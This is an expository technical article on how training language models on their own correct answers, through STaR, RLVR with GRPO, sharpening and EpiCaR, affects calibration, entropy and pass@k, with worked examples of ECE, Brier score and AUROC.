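# Overconfidence from Training Language Models on Their Own Correct Reasoning

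## Calibration and training on a model's own correct answers

Developers often use a kind of self-training to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts many problems, an automatic checker marks the attempts, and the developers train the model further on those that reached the right answer. This method raises accuracy and needs few human-written solutions. It can also make the model overconfident, meaning that its average confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct.

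A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration matters when someone has to decide whether to act on an answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a network with low confidence should pass the patient to a human doctor. This works only if low confidence means a high chance of error. Some researchers argue that training for accuracy regularly worsens calibration, and they call this loss the calibration cost. The size of the loss, and whether a better training objective can avoid it, depend a good deal on how one defines a model's confidence.

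### Three ways to read a model's confidence

At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and a sampling procedure draws one token from that distribution. On reasoning problems the model first writes out intermediate steps, which the literature calls a reasoning path, a rationale or a chain of thought, and then the final answer. Since the draws are random, a second run on the same question can produce a different path, and that path may or may not arrive at the same answer. (Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the randomness.)

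Suppose the model works through a problem and ends with 48. One measure of its confidence in 48 is sequence probability, which comes from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply them all together:

$$\mathrm{Conf}(y)=\prod_{i=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid q,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the response, and $\pi_\theta$ the probability that the model assigns to it. The product shrinks as responses get longer, so 200 tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.13. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) instead takes the mean of the token probabilities, which would be 0.99 for the same response. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, average over only the tokens of the final answer. They point out that these tokens get a high probability however poor the reasoning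 was, because the model has usually settled on an answer before it reaches the answer field.

Sample agreement ignores wording. One draws $M$ responses to the same question and counts how many reach the same final answer:

$$c(o)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[a(o^{(m)})\equiv a(o)\big]$$

where $a(o)$ is the final answer in response $o$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* uses ten samples. For mathematics a simple program can match the answers, but for factual questions the same work needs a second language model to judge whether two phrasings mean the same thing.

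For stated confidence, one asks the model. It can write a number next to its answer, or it can receive its own solution back with the question of whether the answer is correct. In the yes/no version, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, compute

$$c=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words as its next token.

These readings can differ, even for one model on one question. Ten responses may word their reasoning differently, so that each has a tiny sequence probability under the product formula, and still all end in 48, so that sample agreement is 1.0. Asked whether 48 is correct, the same model might give "yes" a probability of only 0.4. These numbers are probabilities of different events, so training can change one without changing another. Fine-tuning on solutions directly changes the probabilities of solution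 tokens, but it affects the yes/no verdict only through whatever the two tasks share inside the network.

Researchers also disagree about which measure of confidence is most reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found sample agreement better than stated confidence. It finds that the measure that appears best can change with the setup of the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. Each measure also has many variants. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 10 are based on tokens, 13 on the consistency of samples and 4 on what the model states. Consistency can also mislead, because a model can give the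 same wrong answer every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that this problem led Zhang and colleagues (2023) to look for agreement between different models, which often make different mistakes.

### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Perfect calibration means that, for every confidence level $p$, the probability of a correct answer among answers given with confidence $p$ is exactly $p$. A finite test set rarely has many answers at exactly one level, so researchers group them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

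$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-a_i)^2$$

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ranking. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

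$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(q_{\text{right}}>q_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(q_{\text{right}}=q_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For ECE and the Brier score, lower is better.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and three in each group are right. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second, and ECE is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0=0.15$. For the Brier score, the 0.9 group contributes $3\times0.01+2\times0.81=1.65$ and the 0.6 group contributes $3\times0.16+2\times0.36=1.20$. Dividing the sum by ten gives 0.285. For AUROC, there are 24 ways to pair one of the six right answers with one of the four wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs and the lower in 6, and the other 12 are ties. Each tie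 counts as half, so AUROC is $(6+6)/24=0.5$. The model's confidences are therefore off by a moderate amount on average, and they carry no information about which answers are right.

ECE alone would not have revealed that second fact, and it can be misleading in a way that matters a lot for a model in training. For example, a model might assign 0.95 confidence to every answer both before and after training raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%.

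| | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.4525 | 0.2725 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.95 |

ECE has nearly halved, even though the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. The Brier score also falls, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. Ma and colleagues warn that during reinforcement learning ECE "may decrease trivially as accuracy improves". They also report a variant that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, but in this example the variant equals ECE and falls with it. The pattern also occurs in practice. In one experiment by Damani and colleagues, training for correctness lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 while AUROC slipped from 0.54 to 0.50.

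In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) studied this weakness of ECE. They resampled one question-answering system's predictions so that its accuracy was 10%, 50% or 90%, and ECE fell as accuracy rose, although the system had not changed. They also gave every test answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on a separate set of questions. This method had the lowest ECE of any they tested (0.02 on familiar data), even though a constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a small study with five human judges per condition, people told right answers from wrong ones somewhat better using confidences with an ECE of 0.33 than using those with an ECE of 0.05.

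Si and colleagues propose a different metric, MacroCE, which averages the absolute error in confidence separately over right and wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two. A model that always reports the same confidence scores 0.5, whatever its accuracy. However, absolute error favours confidences of 0 and 1, and Si and colleagues acknowledge that some uses call for intermediate values.

Binning can hide miscalibration. For example, a model might give ten answers with confidence 0.82, all correct, and ten with confidence 0.88, seven of them correct. It is underconfident by 0.18 in the first group and overconfident by 0.18 in the second. But if all twenty answers fall in one bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning can lower the measured error but never raise it.

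### Proper scoring rules and the kinds of uncertainty

The Brier score belongs to a family called proper scoring rules. A scoring rule $S(q,a)$ gives a number to a forecast $q$ once the outcome $a$ is in, with lower numbers better. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the true probability $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,S(p,a)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\,S(q,a)\quad\text{for all } q$$

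The Brier score is proper because its expected value is lowest when the forecast $q$ equals the true probability $p$. The expected score is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which rearranges to $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$. Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero at $q=p$. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 0.95 has a worse one of 0.2725. The absolute error $|q-a|$, where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is not proper and favors exaggerated forecasts. At the same true probability, its expected value is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1.0. The logarithmic score, $-\log q$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper, but it has no upper limit, so the penalty for a confident mistake can be arbitrarily large.

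The Brier score also splits into three parts, which Yeom and colleagues name as calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) and the uncertainty of the outcomes. In the ten-answer example, the outcomes contribute $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, miscalibration adds $0.5\times0.3^2=0.045$, and resolution subtracts nothing because both groups are equally accurate. The total is again 0.285. Most of the score therefore reflects how often the model is right, which makes models with different accuracy hard to compare on it.

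The term "true probability" needs some care when applied to a mathematics problem. Before the toss of a fair coin, 0.5 is the best possible forecast, and no amount of study improves it. This uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric. Whether 391 is prime already has an answer, and someone who cannot give it lacks a fact or a few minutes of arithmetic. This uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic. Damani and colleagues remark that once a model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 0 or 1. A predictor with limited information or computing time can still be unsure.

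Random sampling makes a model's success on a problem partly a matter of chance. If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, 0.3 is the right forecast for the next attempt. Once that attempt is written, a good judge could inspect it and revise the forecast to near 0 or 1. Agreement among samples measures how much the attempts vary, so it can fail to reveal a gap in knowledge at all if every attempt relies on the same false fact.

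### The STaR loop

Training language models on their own correct reasoning goes back to *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). Later researchers commonly use the loop in the following form.

1. Sample $K$ solutions to each training problem from the current model.
2. Compare the final answer of each solution with the known answer.
3. Discard every solution whose answer is wrong.
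4. Fine-tune the model on the rest, which means adjusting its weights so that it assigns those solutions a higher probability.
5. Return to the first step with the new model, and stop when accuracy no longer improves.

In the original version, Zelikman and colleagues prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with around ten worked examples. They took one greedy solution per problem instead of $K$ random ones, and when it failed, they gave the model a second try with the correct answer as a hint. To avoid overfitting, they restarted from the original GPT-J in every round and fine-tuned it on the newly collected solutions, whereas Yeom and colleagues continue from the previous round's model. Taking $K$ samples per problem tilts the data towards what the model could already do, because an easy problem can supply $K$ training solutions and a hard one none.

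The checker tests only the final answer. Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better on average than reasoning that does not. This is surely true, but a lucky guess also passes. Each question in CommonsenseQA, one of their test sets, has five options, so a blind guess would pass one time in five.

Zelikman and colleagues also write the loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward and training makes rewarded behaviour more probable. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the direction of improvement is

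$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p_M(\hat y_i,\hat r_i\mid x_i)\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is the problem, $\hat r_i$ the model's reasoning, $\hat y_i$ its answer and $y_i$ the correct one. For a wrong answer the indicator is zero and the whole term disappears. A wrong solution thus loses probability only indirectly, when correct ones gain and the total has to stay at 1. The training data also contain no wrong solution with a label marking it as wrong, and Yeom and colleagues see in this gap a main cause of the overconfidence that follows.

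### RLVR and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the wrong solutions in play. A checker gives each sampled solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm that most work on the subject uses is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of $G$ solutions, and GRPO scores every solution against its own group:

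$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of solution $i$. Training raises the probability of every token in the solution if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. The standard version also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If 15 of the 16 are correct, the single wrong solution has an advantage of −3.87 and the others have 0.26 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When all 16 solutions have the same reward, the numerator is zero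 and the model learns nothing from the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions a small constant in the denominator, which prevents division by zero in this case.

STaR discards wrong answers, while GRPO makes them less likely. *DeepSeekMath* draws this contrast between GRPO and a close relative of STaR that fine-tunes on fresh correct samples and "does not penalize incorrect responses". In principle, this gives GRPO a corrective that STaR lacks, but its reward has no term for confidence. Damani and colleagues stress that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer gets the same reward as a mistake. Under RLVR, a guess with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.1 and "I don't know" has a reward of 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess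 could be correct.

RLVR has since become the standard method for training reasoning models, but STaR-style selection is still used. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both. DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, using only GRPO, with 16 samples per question and a reward for correctness and format. This raised its accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek ran a round of reinforcement learning, then a round of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning, and then more reinforcement learning. Work on calibration in 2026, including that of Ma and colleagues, commonly uses a GRPO-trained model as the baseline.

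## How keeping only correct answers concentrates probability

STaR and RLVR both make correct solutions more probable, but a perfect filter treats all correct solutions alike. Most of the narrowing comes from using few samples and from gradient training, which reinforces what the model already does often, rather than from the filter itself. A model can also narrow a lot without becoming overconfident.

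### Selection with unlimited samples

Suppose a model knows two correct ways to solve a problem. It takes path A with probability 0.30 and path B with probability 0.10, and it goes wrong the remaining 0.60 of the time. If developers could draw unlimited samples, keep the correct ones and fit the model to them exactly, each correct path $y$ would end up with its conditional probability:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}$$

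The chance of a correct solution is 0.40, so A rises to 0.75 and B to 0.25. A remains three times as likely as B. A second round would change nothing, because every sample is now correct. Sample agreement on the right answer and accuracy on the problem have both risen from 0.40 to 1.0, so the model's confidence is justified.

### What a few samples lose

Real training sets contain only a few samples per problem. With 4 samples, the chance of missing path B is $0.9^4$, or 66%, while the chance of missing path A is 24%. The training set contains A but not B 53% of the time, and contains both only 23% of the time.

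This is sampling error rather than bias, since B still makes up a quarter of the correct samples on average. But the errors don't cancel out over repeated rounds, because a path that has dropped to zero can't come back. Suppose a model starts at 0.75 and 0.25, and in each round it draws four correct solutions and copies their proportions exactly. The chance that two random solutions take different paths starts at 0.375 and shrinks by a quarter per round on average, to about 0.09 after five rounds. Eventually one path has all the probability, and three times out of four that path is A. Biologists call this process genetic drift. It is much slower with more samples. With 64 correct solutions per round, the average shrinkage would be 1/64 per round.

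A real model should lose paths more slowly than this. Fine-tuning rarely copies the data exactly, and a method that disappears from one problem's samples may still appear in another's. Restarting from the original weights in each round, as Zelikman and colleagues did, should also restore some of the paths lost in earlier rounds.

STaR can train much more on easy problems than on hard ones. If the model samples 8 solutions per problem, a problem it solves 90% of the time adds 7.2 solutions to the training set on average. One it solves 10% of the time adds 0.8 on average, and 43% of the time it adds none. The easy problem therefore gets nine times the weight, although the model has little left to learn from it. The version of STaR that Yeom and colleagues build on has this bias because their algorithm adds every correct sample to the training set, with no limit per problem.

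Repeating the process can increase or reduce the imbalance. If the next model solves the easy problem 99% of the time and the hard one only 5%, the ratio grows to about 20. If practice on easy problems also helps with the hard one and raises its solve rate to 30%, the ratio falls to 3.3. Limiting the number of solutions kept per problem would remove most of the imbalance, but it can't help a problem with no correct sample.

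GRPO largely avoids this particular skew. If 7 of 8 solutions to a problem are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.38. If only 1 of 8 is correct, that solution has an advantage of 2.65. The advantages of the correct solutions add up to 2.65 for both problems.

### The comparison with model collapse

Yeom and colleagues describe training on correct solutions alone as a form of model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues' (2023) term for what happens when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. A finite sample misses rare cases, so the next model never learns them, and over the generations the distribution loses its tails. Yeom and colleagues argue that a STaR-trained model likewise converges on "low-variance point estimates" and loses the tails it needs to represent uncertainty.

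The comparison holds for the loss of path B, which results from chance in sampling in both cases. It is weaker for accuracy, because STaR has a checker and plain recursive training does not. If the model in the example trained on all its samples, and its errors all followed a single wrong path, drift would leave it with that path 60% of the time. With the checker, the surviving path always ends in the right answer. The checker adds outside information in every round, so accuracy can rise, whereas unfiltered training would at best preserve it.

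However, the checker doesn't distinguish between correct paths, so it doesn't protect diversity among them. It also provides less information as training goes on. A verdict of right or wrong carries one bit of information on a problem the model solves half the time, but only about 0.08 bits on average when the success rate is 99%. By then the filter passes nearly everything, so another round on the same problem is close to the unfiltered recursion that Shumailov and colleagues studied. The checker also doesn't cover problems outside the training set, where a narrower model can concentrate its probability on a wrong answer.

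### Does the objective require a single path?

Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim about RLVR. In their first proposition, they state that without a term that rewards entropy (a measure of spread), any optimal solution puts all its probability on one correct path. They conclude that overconfidence is built into this kind of training.

The proposition that the optimum puts all probability on a single correct path is wrong as stated. The objective is the total probability of correct paths, so if A and B are both correct, putting 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B scores 1, the same as putting 1 on A. The proof relies on the fact that a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where all the probability is on one path. But when two corners tie, every mixture of them is also optimal. The detailed proof in the appendix shows that any distribution over correct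 paths reaches the best value, and it derives a single path only for optima at a corner. The proposition holds in full only for a problem with exactly one correct path.

If training does collapse onto one path, then the cause must lie in how the model moves towards the optimum. A simple model is enough to show the effect. Give each path $y$ its own score, or logit, and turn the logits into probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating and normalising. The gradient of expected accuracy $J$ with respect to the logit $z_y$ is

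$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-J\big)$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one. The factor $\pi(y)$ is there because the model can only reinforce a path when it samples it, and it samples common paths more often. At the start $J$ is 0.40, so the gradient is 0.18 for A and 0.06 for B. Both are equally correct, but A gains three times as fast. Treating the wrong 0.60 as a single path and following the exact gradient in small steps gives these probabilities:

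| | Path A (correct) | Path B (correct) | Wrong path | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Exact selection | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient ascent, at 74% accuracy | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Gradient ascent, at 99% accuracy | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 |

If the steps continue forever, B's share goes to zero. Gradient training therefore ends up at a single path in this example, even though the objective scores A and B equally. This narrowing happens even without chance variation in sampling. STaR avoids it to the extent that it fits a fixed set of solutions, because the model's proportions stop changing once they match those in the set. Reinforcement learning draws new solutions after each update, so A's larger share produces more samples of A, which increase its share further. Real networks share weights across paths and problems, so the sizes in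 the table shouldn't be taken as predictions.

A penalty for drifting away from the original model changes the optimum itself. This penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. With weight $\beta$ on the penalty, the best distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The probability of every correct path is multiplied by the same factor, so A stays three times as likely as B. In theory, the KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse. But many recent training runs leave it out, including those of Ma and colleagues, who set its weight to zero.

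Ma and colleagues also need to show that collapse leads to overconfidence. They argue that a model with extreme logits on a training problem will also have extreme logits on slightly different problems, because logits vary continuously with the input. Whether an answer is correct can change abruptly, so the model will be confident and wrong on some of the new problems. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. Continuity guarantees only that the logits stay extreme in some neighbourhood of each training problem. It doesn't determine how large that neighbourhood is or how often the model is wrong inside it.

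### Sharpening without a checker

Some self-training uses no checker at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call it sharpening when a model trains towards the responses that it is already most certain of. In the version they analyse, the reward for a response is its log-probability under the original model. Putting this reward into the KL formula gives

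$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, sharpening squares and rescales every probability. In the running example, path A falls from 0.30 to 0.20, B falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and the wrong path rises from 0.60 to 0.78. A checker's reward with the same $\beta$ would give 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. Researchers often describe RLVR as sharpening too, but RLVR makes a confident mistake less likely, while sharpening in the sense of Huang and colleagues makes it more likely. Their kind of sharpening helps only where the model's most probable response is also a good one.

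Huang and colleagues took up to 50 samples per question from several small and medium-sized models and kept the one with the highest probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task. It didn't always beat greedy decoding, but it did for at least one model on each task. They then fine-tuned models on the selected responses. One model, Phi3.5-Mini, improved on its original greedy accuracy by 19% on competition mathematics problems (MATH), 12% on logic puzzles, and 2% on school arithmetic.

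Selection sometimes lowered accuracy as the number of samples grew. One cause was a weak starting model, whose probabilities poorly predicted quality. Another was response length, because short responses have higher probability and some left out the reasoning the problem needed. Both failures matter for calibration because sharpening raises sequence probability by design, whether or not accuracy improves. Huang and colleagues report accuracy and likelihood for their fine-tuned models but don't test whether the new confidence is justified.

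Their theory also bounds what a model can find in its own samples. Any such method needs a number of samples that grows with the average of $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the model's most probable response. A response with probability 0.01 takes around a hundred samples to appear once. Selection by a checker has a similar limit, since a correct path that is never sampled can't become training data.

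### The loss of entropy in reinforcement learning

Researchers usually track narrowing in reinforcement learning through entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

Entropy falls from 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely to 0.06 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless developers step in to prevent it. According to Leon Ericsson's 2025 summary of the paper, the team trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms, including GRPO, and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

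Cui and colleagues fit the relation between performance $R$ and entropy with a simple curve:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

On this curve, performance rises as entropy falls, reaching its maximum of $b-a$ at zero entropy. They interpret this as the model trading entropy for accuracy until no entropy is left.

They trace the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit. To first order, entropy falls when the update mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary that Cui's team wrote for the documentation of the training library verl, explains this in terms of rewards: reinforcing a likely choice lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. In the two-path example, entropy rises at first, while training takes probability from a dominant wrong path, and then falls once A is in the lead. The mostly positive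 covariance in real runs is therefore an empirical finding about models whose likely tokens tend to be good ones, and it need not hold for a model that is usually wrong.

The curve describes runs without intervention, not accuracy in general. Cui's team tried two remedies that restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. The better one, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty to those tokens only. When plain GRPO's entropy plateaued, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. verl lists average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks of 40.6 for KL-Cov and 38.6 for GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 52.2 and 45.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Much of the entropy loss under GRPO is therefore unnecessary for better reasoning.

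Lower entropy raises one measure of confidence, sequence probability, almost by definition. Entropy is the average negative log-probability of a sampled token, so a fall from 0.69 to 0.06 raises the typical (geometric mean) token probability from 0.50 to about 0.95. Sample agreement does not necessarily rise, because it does not depend on wording.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Entropy doesn't reveal whether a model has lost anything useful. One way to find out is to give it many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ samples is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$ per attempt, the expected value is

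$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 98% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.49, but average pass@256 falls from almost 1 to 0.5 because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they compared open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. When the researchers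 trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while its pass@256 fell steadily.

A histogram of a 7-billion-parameter model's success rates on Minerva shows that, after training, more problems have rates near 1 and fewer have low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more also have a rate of exactly 0. This fits the effect of keeping only correct answers, which makes frequent successes more frequent and tends to eliminate occasional ones.

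Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the base model's success, although a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-arithmetic problems that the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had done so for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

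Lost entropy accounts for only part of the decline. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Extra randomness evidently can't restore a solution method that training has made improbable. Training with 32 samples per problem instead of 8 also helped a little but didn't close the gap.

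Their test of the KL penalty is harder to reconcile with theory. Compared with no penalty, a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although an exact optimum under the penalty would preserve the relative odds of correct paths. With a weight this small, the optimum is extremely close to that of maximizing accuracy alone, so the penalty may have little effect on the course of training. That doesn't explain why pass@128 was lower than with no penalty.

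Yue and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it already had. This is more contested than the narrowing itself. Part of their evidence comes from only two competition problems, on which the trained model's responses resembled ones the base model was already likely to write. They also leave open whether much longer training would overtake the base model. The 2026 paper *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned order. The dispute matters less for calibration, because a model can learn new methods and still be overconfident in its mistakes.

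### When narrowing becomes overconfidence

The effect of narrowing on calibration depends on how accuracy changes. Suppose that on every problem a model gives one answer 45% of the time, a second answer 30% of the time, and five others 5% of the time each. Its final answer is the most common one, and its confidence is 45%. If that answer is right on 45% of problems, the model is perfectly calibrated.

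Sharpening the answers with $\beta=1$ squares these probabilities and rescales them. The most probable answer's share becomes $0.2025/0.305$, or 0.66. The ranking of the answers hasn't changed, so the most probable answer is still right on 45% of problems, and the model is now overconfident by 0.21. For accuracy to match the higher confidence, training has to change which answer ranks first on some problems where the original top answer was wrong.

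A checker can bring this about on problems similar to the training set. Suppose that it does, but that the improvement carries over only weakly to unfamiliar problems, while the narrowing carries over in full:

| Problems | Confidence before | Accuracy before | Confidence after | Accuracy after | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
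| Unfamiliar | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The distribution narrows equally in both rows, but this causes calibration error only in the second, where the problems are unfamiliar. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar problems, average confidence would be 0.66, accuracy 0.58 and ECE 0.08, half the ECE on unfamiliar problems alone. On a test set drawn only from problems like those in training, ECE would be zero.

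*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 analysis of RLVR, finds that models that lose more entropy are also more badly calibrated. This is an association, and longer or more aggressive training could cause both. The paper also reports that entropy falls faster on prompts similar to the training data than on others. Narrowing therefore does spread beyond the training problems, but less than assumed in the table. Ma and colleagues also found that, during GRPO training, the model's confidence rose on competition problems that it often still got wrong.

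The pass@k results don't show whether a model's wrong answers are varied or concentrated, because they count only correct answers. When a model's success rate on a problem drops to zero, its 256 attempts might end in 200 different wrong answers or in the same wrong answer every time. Sample agreement would be low in the first case, so a user could tell that something was wrong, but it would be 1.0 in the second.

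## Repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions, with and without self-evaluation

STaR never trains a model on wrong solutions marked as wrong. Yeom and colleagues added such examples to the loop in a method called EpiCaR (for "epistemically-calibrated reasoning") and compared it with plain STaR. EpiCaR makes models better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, but it doesn't reliably bring average confidence closer to accuracy. The same experiments give only weak evidence that STaR harms calibration.

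The researchers ran both methods for three rounds on six open models: Meta's Llama-3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The training problems came from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The preprint gives the size of the training split as 12,500, which is probably a mistake because the whole collection is that size, including 5,000 test problems. At test time, each model wrote one greedy solution per problem, and the researchers measured its stated confidence with the yes/no question.

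Yeom and colleagues released the preprint in January 2026 and published the final version at the ACL conference in July. In both abstracts, they claim better accuracy and calibration than the baselines, particularly for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and claim that 10 samples from EpiCaR can match 30 from STaR. In the published abstract, they specify that STaR's samples go to a majority vote while EpiCaR's are weighted by confidence. They also drop the preprint's remark that the saving in samples applies to "capable models", although it fails for the two smallest Llama models. The detailed results below are from the preprint.

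### How EpiCaR trains a verdict

EpiCaR keeps the STaR loop, which trains the model on its own correct solutions, but also uses every solution, right or wrong, to train the model to judge correctness. Each judgement example contains the problem, the solution, a question asking whether the answer is correct, and the word "yes" or "no".

The same model therefore learns to solve problems and to judge solutions. An earlier method, V-STaR, trains a separate model as the judge.

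Yeom and colleagues don't set a weight for either task, so the mix of training examples depends on how often the model succeeds. At a success rate of 8%, 100 solutions yield 8 examples of reasoning and 100 verdicts, 92 of them "no". At 45%, they yield 45 examples of reasoning and 55 verdicts of "no". The researchers see this as a natural curriculum, in which a weak model first learns mainly to judge its own solutions wrong.

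However, counting examples overstates the verdicts' share of the training. The loss is the usual one for language models, the sum of $-\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t})$ over the tokens $w_t$. If each solution has 200 tokens, 45 correct solutions contribute 9,000 terms and the 100 verdicts contribute only 100. Taken literally, the formula would also train the model to write the wrong solutions that appear in the judgement examples, so the loss on those examples presumably covers only the verdict.

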